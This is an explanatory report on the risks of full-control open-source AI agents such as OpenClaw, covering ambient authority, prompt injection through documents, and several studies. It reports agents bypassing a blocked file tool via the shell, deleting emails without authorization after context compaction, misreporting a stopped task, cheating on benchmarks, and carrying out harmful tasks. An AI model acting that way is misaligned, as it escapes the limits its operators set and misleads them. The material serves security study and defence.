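# Security and safety risks of open-source AI agents with full control of a computer

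## How a full-control agent turns a request into actions

A full-control agent is a program that lets a language model act on a computer with most or all of the user's access. The user types or speaks a request in plain language, and the agent runs commands, opens files, drives a web browser or sends messages until it has finished the task. The best-known open-source example is OpenClaw, which the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. SiliconANGLE's *OpenClaw just gave everyone version 2.0 and it comes with major updates* (2026) contrasts OpenClaw, which carries out tasks on the user's computer or in the cloud, with chatbots that only answer questions in a browser tab.

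Giving an AI agent more access makes it more interesting to use and more dangerous, according to Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, in an interview for Goldman's *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams*, an opinion piece by an employee of a security firm, says OpenClaw commonly reaches email, calendars, documents and, depending on the set-up, financial tools and the command line. An agent can do damage because it makes a mistake, because an attacker gets text in front of the model, or because the agent or its add-ons contain bad code. One proposed remedy is a sandbox, a restricted environment whose limits on files, processes and network access are set outside the agent. How much a sandbox would help depends on what the agent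 does between the request and the result.

### The model and the loop

A language model cannot change anything on a computer by itself. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a function that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each possible next token. Software generates text by repeatedly picking a token, adding it to the sequence and calling the function again. The function has no side effects and keeps nothing between calls. If asked to delete a file, the model may well produce the sentence "I have deleted the file" even though the file is still there.

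An agent wraps this function in a loop. The surrounding program sends the model the request and a list of tools, such as "run a shell command" or "read a file". The model then produces either a text reply or a tool call. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* describes a tool call as structured output that names one tool and the parameters to run it with. The program intercepts the tool call, executes it, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The loop normally ends when the model replies without making another tool call. If the model makes its tool calls one at a time, a task with *n* tool calls needs *n* + 1 calls to the model, and each call includes the results of the earlier steps.

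The program runs some checks on the model's proposed action before executing it. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, the software compares the arguments of every tool call with a schema, a formal description of what that tool accepts. It never executes a call that the model left unfinished when it reached its output limit. If the model writes a tool call as ordinary text, the software does not run it but can ask for the call again through the proper interface. These checks only cover the form of a call, so a command that deletes a folder can pass them as easily as one that lists its contents. Somebody has to add a rule to block the first and allow the second. OpenClaw lets developers attach code that blocks a tool call before it runs. Another option is an approval prompt, which asks a person to accept or refuse the action.

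Hermes, another open-source agent, uses the same loop as OpenClaw. According to Nous Research's *Agent Loop Internals*, the Hermes core assembles the prompt, calls the model, executes the tool calls, and keeps the history.

### The gateway, memory files and skills

A full-control agent needs a process that keeps running to receive requests. In OpenClaw this is the gateway, which passes incoming messages to the model and dispatches the tool calls. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* specifies one gateway per host (the computer and user account on which the agent runs), and this process holds the connections to WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord, Signal and iMessage. By default, it accepts connections from its control programs only at an address that other computers cannot reach. After a pairing step, phones and other computers can join as "nodes" and offer the agent their camera, screen recording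 or location. The gateway also keeps a schedule, so the agent can start work without anyone sending a message. *Gateway*, justinhuangcode's walkthrough of the source code, places the messaging channels, agent loop, schedule and memory all inside this single process.

The model retains nothing between calls, so the agent has to keep lasting information in files. Nous Research's *OpenClaw Migration*, a guide for people moving to Hermes, lists three of these files: SOUL.md, which sets the agent's persona; USER.md, which holds notes about the user; and MEMORY.md, which holds things to remember. OpenClaw inserts such plain-text context files into the system prompt, the block of standing instructions that precedes the conversation, so a line added to one of them can still influence the agent days later.

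A skill is an installable package of written instructions, often with scripts, for doing a task. To save space, the agent loads skills in stages, as the technical primer *Agent Skills* describes. At startup, the model gets only the name and a short description of each skill. It gets the full instructions when a task matches the description, and it gets scripts or reference documents only if those instructions point to them. The model, rather than the user, selects the skill, partly based on a description that the skill's author wrote.

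### Accounts, and two ways of acting

An operating system runs every program under some account and checks that account's rights whenever the program opens a file or starts another program. A standard user account can read and change its owner's documents, use the owner's logged-in browser and run most software, but it cannot alter the system or open other people's private files. An administrator account (root, on Linux) can do both and can usually switch off security software.

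An agent that runs under someone's account has all of that account's rights, even if the task needs only a few of them. Computer scientists call this ambient authority. Li and colleagues, who studied coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code rather than OpenClaw, describe it as running "at ring 0", after the processor mode in which the core of an operating system runs. Their claim is about the inside of the agent, where text from a stranger ranks no lower than text from the user. It isn't literal, because an agent under a standard account lacks the operating system core's power over the machine.

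An agent can act on a computer in two broad ways. The first is through the shell, a text interface where typed commands do things like list a folder, move a file or start a program. The shell is fast and exact, and a language model handles it easily because both the command and the result are text. The second is to use the screen, pointer and keyboard as a person would. The agent's software takes a screenshot, and the model returns an instruction such as "click at this position" or "type these words". The software then moves the pointer or presses the keys, and sends the model a new screenshot. This is slower, and the agent can click the wrong button, but it works with programs that have no text interface.

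OpenClaw relies mainly on the shell and on files, but it has gradually added computer use and browser control. realvco's *OpenClaw Release Notes* (2026), an unofficial list, includes "Codex Computer Use" as a theme of the 27 April version. OpenClaw's own notes for v2026.8.2 (OpenClaw, 2026) describe browser control through a Chrome extension.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose an operator (the person whose commands the agent should obey) runs OpenClaw on a laptop under a standard user account. The agent uses a commercial model over the internet. Some weeks ago, the operator connected a mailbox and installed a skill for searching it. Now the operator says aloud, "Find the March invoices in my email and put the totals in a spreadsheet."

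The microphone records the sentence, and in the simplest arrangement a speech-recognition program, which may run on the laptop or on a company's servers, turns it into text before the language model receives it. *openclaw 2026.5.26-beta.1* (2026), a set of release notes from May, mentions a live Talk mode and a wake name, a spoken word that activates the agent, along with changes to keep background speech from activating it. A plain transcript doesn't prove who spoke the words, which matters for attacks on speech input.

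The gateway assigns the text to a session and assembles the prompt. The task then takes five tool calls, and therefore six calls to the model.

| Step | What the model newly reads | Permission used |
|---|---|---|
| Operator speaks; software transcribes | Nothing yet | Microphone; network, if a remote service does the transcription |
| Gateway builds the prompt and calls the model | OpenClaw's base instructions, the tool list, names and descriptions of skills, memory files, earlier conversation, the transcribed request | Reading the agent's own folder; the model provider's access key; network |
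| Tool call 1: open the mail skill | The skill's full instructions | Reading files |
| Tool call 2: search the mailbox | Sender, subject and date of each match | Running a command; the stored mail login; network |
| Tool call 3: fetch four messages and save their attachments | The text of the four messages and the attachments' file names | The mail login; network; writing files |
| Tool call 4: extract the text of three PDF invoices | Everything written in the PDFs, including text too small or faint for a person to notice | Running a program; reading files |
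| Tool call 5: write and run a short script that builds the spreadsheet | The script's output or error message | Running new code; writing to the Documents folder |
| Final reply, which the laptop reads aloud | Nothing new | Loudspeaker; writing the session record |

Three of the four emails have a PDF attached, and the fourth gives the amount in its body. In the request, "March invoice" could mean one dated, received or due in March. The model will usually use one of these meanings without checking with the user, and the finished file, march-invoices.xlsx, may not show which.

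No step uses administrator rights. The mailbox, documents and stored logins all belong to the ordinary account, as does nearly everything else on the laptop that its owner values.

By the fourth tool call, the model's input contains text written by OpenClaw's developers, the author of the mail skill, the operator and four people who sent invoices, plus whatever earlier sessions left in the memory files. Li and colleagues observe that all such text reaches one model, which cannot tell the sources apart. Each call also sends the accumulated text to the model's provider, so the invoices have left the laptop by then. If the model ran on the laptop, that text would stay there.

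An agent using screenshots would produce the same file by opening webmail in the browser, typing "invoice" into the search box, clicking on each result and copying the amounts into a spreadsheet program. It would need permission to record the screen and to control the mouse and keyboard. On a Mac, for example, the user has to grant these permissions separately. The model would also receive whatever else was on screen, such as the subject lines of unrelated emails or a chat notification in the corner.

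### From Open Interpreter to OpenClaw 2.0

Programs of this kind are recent. Open Interpreter, an open-source project released in 2023, let a language model write code and run it on the user's own machine from a terminal window. In October 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave developers a test version of "computer use", which uses the screenshot method.

Steinberger's project began as Warelay, a relay between WhatsApp and a model. It became CLAWDIS in December 2025 and Clawdbot in January 2026. After Anthropic complained that this name resembled "Claude", the project became Moltbot on 27 January, then OpenClaw three days later. *Agents Unleashed*, a newsletter article written at the height of the excitement, mentions a late-January post about the project on the forum Hacker News. In mid-February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI. He also announced a plan to hand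 OpenClaw to an independent foundation, as the programmer Simon Willison reported in *15th February 2026* (2026). The OpenClaw Foundation now looks after the project.

Adoption is hard to measure. OpenClaw's page on GitHub, the site that hosts its code, had 247,000 stars at the start of March 2026 and about 373,000 in May, but a star is only a one-click bookmark, and many people bookmark software they never install. Xataka's *Hace un año instalé OpenClaw y he matado más agentes que Tamagotchis*, a Spanish retrospective from November 2026, describes people queuing in Shenzhen to have it installed and mentions products from Xiaomi and LG that run on top of it. The article also reports that 42,000 copies were exposed to the internet at one point, which is perhaps a rough minimum for installations at the time.

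Version 2.0, officially v2026.8.1, came out on 30 August 2026. In its announcement, OpenClaw counted 933 contributors and more than 16,000 pull requests (proposed code changes), roughly half of all those the project had ever merged. The new installer starts from what is already on the computer, including ChatGPT or Claude subscriptions and access keys, so newcomers get a working agent sooner. Reviewers objected that sandboxing was still off by default. Releasebot's *OpenClaw Release Notes* (2026), an aggregator, lists 2026.11.3, of 10 November, as the newest stable version. With this much code changing, a flaw found in February may be gone by autumn, and a clean result from February is weak evidence that the autumn version is safe.

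### What "third-party" means

An agent is third-party software when its maker supplies neither the operating system it runs on nor the model it uses. OpenClaw is a typical example. OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* (2026) added support for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, and the operator chooses among these and other models. Claude Code is a partial exception, since Anthropic makes both the agent and the model it usually uses.

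In the invoice example, Apple or Microsoft may have written the operating system, the OpenClaw Foundation and its volunteers the agent, OpenAI the model, and a stranger the mail skill, which the operator downloaded from ClawHub, the project's public catalogue. These suppliers are not fully independent. Steinberger works at OpenAI, and in a post for OpenClaw on the project's security, he thanks OpenAI for free use of its models and Tencent for full-time maintainers. But each supplier can change its own part without asking the others. Only the operator has a relationship with all of them, and the operator has probably read none of the code.

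## The authority such an agent holds

An agent's authority is the full range of effects it could cause, whatever it was asked to do. In the invoice example, the operator asked for one spreadsheet, but the agent could also have emptied the mailbox or copied every photograph on the laptop, because the account it ran under allowed both.

### Authority, permission, capability and autonomy

A permission is a formal grant that a system checks, such as "this account may read this file" or "this app may record the screen". *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) uses "authority" more broadly, for everything a program can cause, either through its own permissions or through other programs that act for it. In the paper's example, Alice has permission to read a system file and Bob doesn't. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file without having permission.

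Access to a mailbox can give an agent much more authority than its operator granted. Many online shops reset a forgotten password by emailing a link, so an agent that can read the mailbox may be able to get into the operator's shop account, even if the operator never gave it access to the shop. The laptop's settings would not list the shop among the agent's permissions.

Capability is what the model can do, such as writing a working script or reading a badly scanned invoice. Deleting the Documents folder takes one short command, so even a clumsy model with access to the folder can do it, while a very capable model connected only to a calculator can't.

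Autonomy is how long the agent acts without asking anyone. An agent that waits for approval before every tool call may have the same model and account as one that works overnight on a schedule, but the overnight agent can take forty more steps based on an early mistake before its operator wakes up. Switching OpenClaw to a newer model raises its capability without changing its authority, while connecting a bank account raises only its authority.

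### Doors without keys

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder of MIT wrote the standard early account of these questions, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), at a time when many people shared one computer. In their airline example, a reservation clerk may book and cancel seats for passengers whose names he can supply. A boarding clerk may also print the passenger list for his own flights. The airline might withhold that power from the reservation clerk so that a police request for a list goes to a manager.

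To enforce such rules, a computer has to identify who is making a request. Saltzer and Schroeder call the entity that receives authorizations a "principal" and treat it as the unit of accountability. On a laptop, the principal is normally the user account. The operating system can't distinguish an agent running under that account from the user. It has no separate principal for the agent or for a particular task the agent is doing, such as looking for invoices.

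Such an agent holds ambient authority, which *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares this to a world of doors without keys, where each door opens for anyone allowed through. On a Unix system, for example, a program opens a file by giving its name, and the request succeeds or fails depending on the account the program runs under. The program presents no credential for that particular file.

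Miller and Shapiro illustrate the alternative by comparing two Unix commands that copy a file. With `cp`, the user's command shell passes two file names to the copying program as text. The program must then open the files itself, so it needs the right to open any file the user might name. With `cat` and redirection, the shell opens both files first and passes the open files to the program. The program needs no other rights, although an ordinary system still gives it all the rights of the user's account.

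An agent is an extreme case of `cp`, because the operator gives it a description, such as "the March invoices", instead of file names. The agent has to read some irrelevant messages to find the ones that fit. The last step, creating the spreadsheet, could work more like `cat`. By then the agent has settled on three PDFs and the text of one email, so its spreadsheet script could run with access to only those inputs and one output file.

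In 2003, Miller and Shapiro complained that even a game of Solitaire ran with all of its player's authority. It could search the player's email and sell what it found without breaking any rule of the system. That has changed somewhat since then. According to ariadne.space's *delegation of authority from the systems programming perspective* (2022), recent versions of macOS and iOS limit programs to the authority they need, while design flaws in Android leave apps with more than they should have. On a Mac, this limit applies most fully to apps from Apple's App Store, which must run in a sandbox. People usually install a full-control agent from the command line, and an agent installed that way gets most of the authority that Solitaire had.

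### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Ambient authority is more dangerous when a program takes instructions from someone who has less authority than the program. The classic case comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. Hardy, an operating-system designer, tells a "nearly true" story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The company wanted statistics on how people used the compiler, so it gave the compiler permission to write in its own directory, which held both the statistics file and the company's billing file. One user learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system opened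 the file because the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

The user had no right to access that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to specify to the operating system that it was opening the file for the user rather than for Tymshare. Hardy argues that the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources and couldn't keep them separate.

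He then considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse any output file in that directory, but some users might have legitimate files there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but there were other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The engineers did add a way for a program to choose which of its two authorities to use, but soon found applications that needed more than two. At Hardy's last count, the rule for whether a program could open a file contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

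Hardy preferred a design built on unforgeable tickets, which the security literature calls "capabilities". Each ticket identifies one object and proves the holder's right to use it. Under this design, a Tymshare user would have given the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of its name. The user had no ticket for the billing file, so they could not have given one to the compiler.

Li and colleagues say that an agent which obeys instructions hidden in a document is a confused deputy in Hardy's original sense. The comparison is close, but the agent's situation is worse in one respect. The compiler's programmers knew which line of code wrote statistics and which wrote debugging output, so a separate ticket for each would have solved the problem. An agent uses the operator's authority for everything it does, and a single model reads text from every source. Suppose an invoice contains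 an instruction to forward the whole mailbox. If the agent held tickets only for reading mail and writing one spreadsheet, it couldn't forward anything. The invoice's author might still get a false total into the spreadsheet, because the agent needs that ticket for its assigned work.

### What an ordinary account exposes

Even a standard user account reaches most of what a thief would want from a laptop.

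Browser sessions are probably the most valuable part of the agent's authority. When a user logs in, the website stores a cookie in the browser, a piece of data that identifies the browser as already logged in. Anyone with a valid cookie can often use the account without the password or the second factor. Chrome now encrypts its cookies on Windows, which makes them harder for other programs to read, but an agent that controls the browser doesn't need to read them. It can open a webmail page where the user is already logged in.

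Programmers also keep access keys for online services in plain files, or pass them to programs in environment variables, which are settings a program receives when it starts. Li and colleagues tested three coding agents and found that, under all three, a process could read the environment variables of another process belonging to the same user. When asked to read such a secret, OpenAI's Codex CLI printed it in five of five runs and Anthropic's Claude Code in four of five. Google's Gemini CLI masked it every time before printing it.

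Chat programs store message histories on the disk or show them on the screen, so an agent with full control of the computer can read them. An agent connected to WhatsApp or Slack can also send messages, which recipients see under the operator's name.

The agent may also be able to delete backups. If it deletes a file from a synchronised folder, the sync service copies the deletion to the operator's other devices, although many services keep deleted files for some weeks. It can also delete backups on an external drive left plugged in if its account can write to the drive. Deleting the operating system's backup snapshots usually requires administrator rights.

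Windows, macOS and Linux all let a standard user choose programs that start at login. If an agent or one of its skills adds a program to that list, the program will run again after every restart, and it may stay on the machine after the operator has removed the agent.

Compared with all this, the invoice task needs very little:

| | What the invoice task needs | What the agent can reach |
|---|---|---|
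| Mailbox | Reading messages from around March that mention invoices | Every message, and usually deleting and sending too |
| Files | Three PDFs, one new spreadsheet and the agent's own folder | Nearly everything the account can read or change |
| Keys and logins | The mail login and the model provider's key | Other keys in readable files, and the browser's open sessions |
| Programs | A PDF reader and one short script | Any program the user can run |
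| Network | The mail server and the model provider | Any address the laptop can contact |
| Time | A few minutes | As long as the gateway runs, or longer through a start-up item |

The excess authority in the mailbox row is the easiest to remove. An ordinary mail password lets the agent read, delete and send mail, but finding invoices never requires sending any, and some providers offer a read-only login.

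### What macOS permissions and Windows elevation add

macOS puts a second check on top of the account. Even a program running as the user must ask before it reaches certain data or functions, and three of these permissions matter most for an agent.

The macOS Accessibility permission lets a program read the contents of other programs' windows, press their buttons and type into them. Apple built it for people who can't use a mouse or keyboard in the usual way. The permission gives an agent indirect authority of the kind Miller and Shapiro describe. Even if macOS keeps the agent out of the Mail app's files, the agent can open Mail and read what appears. Screen recording lets a program capture the windows of other programs. Full Disk Access opens the stored data of Mail, Messages and Safari, along with Time Machine backups. It doesn't make the agent an administrator, so ordinary file permissions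 still apply.

macOS grants these permissions to an app, with no limit to a particular task. When someone starts a command-line agent from the Terminal app, macOS generally treats the agent's requests as Terminal's. An operator who gave Terminal full disk access two years ago for some other tool has therefore given it to the agent, perhaps without remembering.

Windows mainly restricts what programs can do without administrator rights. An ordinary desktop program can generally take screenshots and send clicks to other programs at the same privilege level without a permission prompt. Programs normally run with standard rights, even under an administrator account, and Windows shows a User Account Control prompt when one requests elevation to administrator rights. By default, the prompt appears on a separate protected screen where an agent can't click it. The operator can approve it, and might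 well do so if the agent has just explained that the installation failed for lack of rights. An elevated agent can install system services and drivers, and programs it starts normally inherit the elevation.

### The 116 mechanisms of "Ring-0 by Default"

Li and colleagues asked which of an operating system's protections an agent has, since an agent manages files, processes, network connections and stored state much as an operating system does. They took a checklist of 116 mechanisms, in 19 groups, from standard operating-system textbooks, because a list drawn from known attacks on agents would omit anything that nobody had attacked yet. They searched for a counterpart to each mechanism in the research literature and in the documentation and available source code of five agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, OpenHands and AutoGPT.

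| Verdict | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic | Works essentially as in an operating system | 11 |
| Degraded | Exists, but its protection depends on the model's obedience or on a check that another route avoids | 26 |
| Missing | No counterpart found | 65 |
| Mutated | Exists, but behaves differently | 14 |

Nine of the 116 are also labeled "novel", for problems that operating systems never had. One example is token use, which costs money when an agent runs out of control.

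Seven of the 11 intact mechanisms are functions, such as reading a file. The other four are protections that work at the boundary between the agent and the host. The missing mechanisms include all six that limit resource use and nine of the 12 for files.

The agent runs on top of a real operating system, which still keeps processes' memory separate and blocks access to other users' private files, so the figure of 65 is not a count of security holes in the laptop. The count also gives a missing debugging tool the same weight as a missing privilege boundary. The researchers based 84 of the 116 verdicts only on their analysis of documentation and design, without testing them.

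Thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI tested 25 of the mechanisms. Each experiment ran in a fresh container (an isolated software environment) with no route to the internet. In some runs a script issued the tool calls, which showed whether the agent's software would block an action regardless of the model. In others a real model made the decisions, normally with five repetitions. All three agents used gpt-6.1-sol for these runs. Sixteen mechanisms behaved as the analysis had predicted, seven needed a more exact description, and two were reclassified from "missing" to "degraded".

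The paper's main finding is that a check inside one tool covers only that tool. Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the project folder, even in "bypass" mode, where the agent doesn't ask for approval, but its shell tool had no such check. In all five runs with a real model, the agent wrote the forbidden file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had blocked it. Network checks had the same gap. The web-fetching tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked which host they were contacting, but a shell command reached an internal host under all three agents. A check on the whole process would cover the shell and anything the shell started.

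Other experiments looked at what the agents rely on later:

- Deleting a memory file left a copy of its text in the session record.
- All three agents accepted a forged entry in a saved session as a message from the user, in eight of eight runs each. Forging one takes write access to the user's files, which the agent itself has.
- In bypass mode, each agent could edit its own settings file. The researchers didn't test whether the agent then adopted the change.
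- Sub-agents (helpers that an agent starts for part of a task) could write outside the project folder exactly when their parent could, in all 45 runs.
- Claude Code reported that it had stopped a background task while the process was still running. Codex CLI stopped its task properly, and Gemini CLI had no tool for stopping one.

Some results were better than expected from the map. A false date in a note had no effect in 30 runs because the agents checked the clock, but they accepted a false time from a tool in all 15 runs. The software mostly lacked checks against overwriting someone else's simultaneous edit, but the real model preserved the other edit in all 99 valid runs, usually by rereading the file. Two agents use a second model to review risky actions, and when the researchers made that reviewer fail, the agents blocked the action every time. The researchers did not test whether the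 reviewer could be persuaded to approve a harmful action.

The samples are small. Li and colleagues point out that five successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 57 per cent, and they chose the 25 mechanisms deliberately rather than at random. They didn't test OpenClaw, but they cite work by Pirch and colleagues on four OpenClaw-style assistants, in which several protections also failed in practice.

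### How far the comparison with ring 0 holds

The processors in most PCs have four privilege levels, or rings, numbered 0 to 3. The kernel, the core of the operating system, runs in ring 0, where it can allocate memory and control the hardware directly. Ordinary programs run in ring 3 and have to request these operations from the kernel. Even a program with administrator rights runs in ring 3, but the kernel grants more of its requests. An agent under a standard account would therefore have to gain administrator rights and then get code into the kernel to reach ring 0.

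Li and colleagues use the term to describe the inside of the agent, which has no equivalent of ring 3, a processor's restricted mode, for handling untrusted text. In that sense, the comparison applies to OpenClaw as much as to the coding agents.

The phrase "by default" in the title is harder to defend, because the shell got past the file restriction in bypass mode, which an operator has to choose. By default, Codex CLI uses a kernel-enforced sandbox and Claude Code asks for approval. OpenClaw fits the title better than the agents in the experiments do, because its sandbox is off unless the operator turns it on.

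On a shared server, a user account has less authority than the kernel, so an agent that goes wrong under one account can't read the other accounts' private files. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that when a system only isolates its users from each other, each might as well have a private computer. A laptop with one user already is a private computer, so isolating users does almost nothing to protect its owner's data. Saltzer and Schroeder sort security violations into unauthorized release of information, unauthorized modification and denial of use. An agent with a standard account can do all three to the operator, for example by emailing out a contract, changing a total and deleting the Documents folder.

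The boundary still protects the machine. Without administrator rights or a system flaw to exploit, the agent can't replace parts of the operating system or install a driver, and it will have trouble disabling the security software or hiding from it. This makes recovery easier because the operator can log in with another account, remove the agent and restore the files from any backup it couldn't reach.

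An operator can also restrict the agent's access by giving it its own user account. The kernel then blocks the agent from opening the operator's private documents because they belong to another user. For the invoice task, the operator would have to share the mail login and one folder with that account, and the agent could still misuse both.

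## Damage without an attacker

An agent with full control of a computer can do harm even if nobody attacks it. It can get a harmless request wrong and, for example, delete the March invoices it was asked to add up. Restricting who can reach the agent doesn't prevent such mistakes. Harm can also come from an operator who deliberately asks for it, such as by requesting threatening emails, or from an outsider who uses prompt injection, where the model mistakes text in a web page or message for an instruction.

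### Misread and misheard requests

In the invoice example, a wrong guess about what "March" means would only produce an incorrect spreadsheet. A wrong guess does more harm if the request is "cancel my Friday booking" and there are two bookings that day. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents on requests where a second record might also match. In one test condition, Qwen3.5-27B often went ahead with an irreversible cancellation. In 63 per cent of those runs, it mentioned the other match in its final message, after the cancellation had gone through. When the action was reversible, 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user about the other match in at most half of those runs. Some agents did ask questions, but they also asked them when the request was clear.

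Spoken instructions add another chance of error. If an operator says "Don't delete the drafts" and the microphone misses the first word, the model receives "delete the drafts," and nothing in the transcript suggests that a word is missing. Someone typing the instruction would see it before sending it.

### Rules that drop out of a long conversation

A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. When a session nears this limit, the agent's software usually has a model summarise the conversation and continues from the summary. This is called compaction. If the user said "don't delete anything until I confirm" only once, an hour earlier, that instruction stays in the model's context only if the summary includes it.

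*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested this on an inbox. The researchers asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told. The software compacted the session once it passed 100,000 tokens, and a scripted message then told the agent to continue, without authorizing any deletion. Across 100 sessions, the agent never deleted emails before compaction, but it did afterwards in 30.

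The summary kept the rule in only 25 of 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted the rule (37 per cent) and in two of the other 25 (8 per cent). When the researchers restated the rule immediately after compaction, the agent deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions, down from 30. A reminder therefore helps, but the agent can still break a rule that is in its context.

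Newer models also drop rules when they summarise their context. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating. On average, summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73 of the three rules, those by GPT-5.4 dropped 1.76 and those by Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51, although the summarising prompt asked for constraints that should persist. The agents that cheated had started cheating before the first summary, so the lost rules can't explain why they began.

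Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 constraints. The summaries kept 81 per cent of them. They lost 6 per cent of the requirements about what to build, but 37 per cent of the instructions about what to leave alone. The researchers suspect that a model writing a summary keeps what is needed to continue the task, which doesn't include prohibitions. They didn't measure whether the lost instructions led to damage.

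In their wider tests, Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept 17 per cent of rules. They didn't count requirements about what to build. They had inserted most of the rules into long conversations about other things, which is probably a harder test than a real session. When they had software extract the rules and store them apart from the summary, over 90 per cent survived.

Even without compaction, agents can become less likely to follow a rule. *Governance Decay* (2026) cites work by Gamage in which agents obeyed prohibitions less and less as a conversation grew, even though the prohibitions were still in the text.

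### Carrying on past a warning sign

Suppose an operator asks an agent to email a project folder to a contractor. The agent opens the folder, finds a file of passwords and sends it with everything else. It had the information it needed to stop, but it prioritized finishing the task.

*Just Do It!?* (2025) calls this tendency "blind goal-directedness" and tests nine models for it on 90 computer tasks. All nine had high rates of it on average, and smaller models looked safer only because they were less able to carry out the harmful action. Prompts that told the agents to consider the context or reflect first reduced the tendency only a little.

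OS-Harm, a benchmark that Kuntz and colleagues published in 2025, has 150 tasks covering all three causes of harm: deliberate misuse, prompt injection and the model's own misbehavior on ordinary requests. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents on it. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did harm on 9.0 per cent of tasks and Claude 4.5 Opus on 9.3 per cent. Two small open models, EvoCUA-8B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, did harm on 37.3 and 40.7 per cent, even with a prompt telling them to refuse harmful actions. These scores combine the three categories, so they don't show how often the agents did harm through their own mistakes.

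Ding and colleagues then built a harder test, OS-BLIND, in which all 300 instructions are harmless. Two experts wrote the tasks by hand, in 12 categories. The agents worked from screenshots of an Ubuntu desktop inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer). An agent that opens a phishing site (a fake login page) passes unless it enters the user's details. The researchers ran each task three times and counted an "attack success" if the agent did harm in at least one run.

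The benchmark's score is the percentage of tasks on which an agent did harm in at least one of three runs. Six open models averaged between 90 and 100 per cent in each of the benchmark's two groups of tasks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 73.0 per cent and Claude 4.5 Opus 48.0 per cent. This measure gives higher rates than a single attempt would, but Opus did harm in all three runs on 89 tasks, or 30 per cent.

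Many of these tasks have no attacker, so "attack success" is a misleading term for them. The benchmark's two groups, "environment-embedded threats" and "agent-initiated harms", don't separate these tasks from the rest, because the second group includes malware that somebody planted. The table therefore regroups the published category results by where the danger comes from. This grouping is approximate because tasks within a category can differ.

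| Where the danger comes from | Categories (number of tasks) | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Claude 4.5 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody set a trap | Phishing (64), pop-ups (50), malware (32), code injection (13) | 121 of 159 (76%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| A harmful website that isn't aimed at the agent | Illegal content (25), risky financial sites (20) | 36 of 45 (80%) | 28 of 45 (62%) |
| No attacker needed | Data exfiltration (25), fraud and forgery (19), system sabotage (14), deceptive agreements (13), misinformation (13), harassment (12) | 62 of 96 (65%) | 39 of 96 (41%) |

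Removing the attacker lowers the rate of harm only slightly. Many tasks in the bottom row harm people other than the operator, such as forwarding an abusive message. The data exfiltration and system sabotage tasks most resemble accidents that hurt the operator. Sonnet failed on 29 of these 39 tasks and Opus on 14.

The timing of refusals helps explain these results. When the Claude models refused a task, they nearly always did so at the first step, but in an accident the danger often appears only at step six or seven.

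Splitting up the work made this worse. Sonnet's rate of harm rose from 73.0 to 92.7 per cent when it was used in CoAct-1, where one model divides the task and another operates the screen. Ding and colleagues checked the cause on 43 tasks. Sonnet did harm on 27.9 per cent of them when given the user's request, and on 79.1 per cent when given the same work as a list of subtasks, where a step such as "type the username" seems harmless on its own.

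Both Claude models date from late 2025, so current models may do better on OS-BLIND, but a later experiment suggests they still make related mistakes. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), users falsely accused agents of errors, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3 often "corrected" work that had been right. If an operator misremembers a total, an agent could introduce errors into a correct spreadsheet.

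### What cannot be undone

The harm a mistake does depends largely on whether anyone can reverse it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's own context from changes to the outside world. Software can always roll back the context by cutting text, but it can only partly roll back changes to the outside world. Reading a file changes nothing, so it needs no rollback. The paper calls an action irreversible if no remedy exists or the remedy is too burdensome.

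*Parallax* (2026) proposes taking a snapshot before the agent overwrites or deletes anything. A snapshot can restore a spreadsheet on the laptop, but it can't recall an email or a published message. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27, including systems that only correct a stored fact. Ways to undo a payment or a deletion were even rarer.

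Delaying a destructive action can also help. In the false-accusation experiment, one safeguard held back deletions and reversals until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed again. This cut unnecessary corrections by about 72 per cent. The agents still confessed to errors they hadn't made, but they destroyed less work.

### The home folder in the group chat

OpenClaw's guide, *Security*, describes an incident from the project's first day. A friendly tester asked the agent, then called Clawd, to run `find ~` and share the output. This command lists the name of every file and folder in the user's home directory. The agent ran it and posted the whole list to a group chat.

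The command changed nothing on the disk, so *Revisable by Design* would classify it as an action that needs no rollback. But nobody can take the list back from people who have read it, and file names can reveal clients, projects or an illness.

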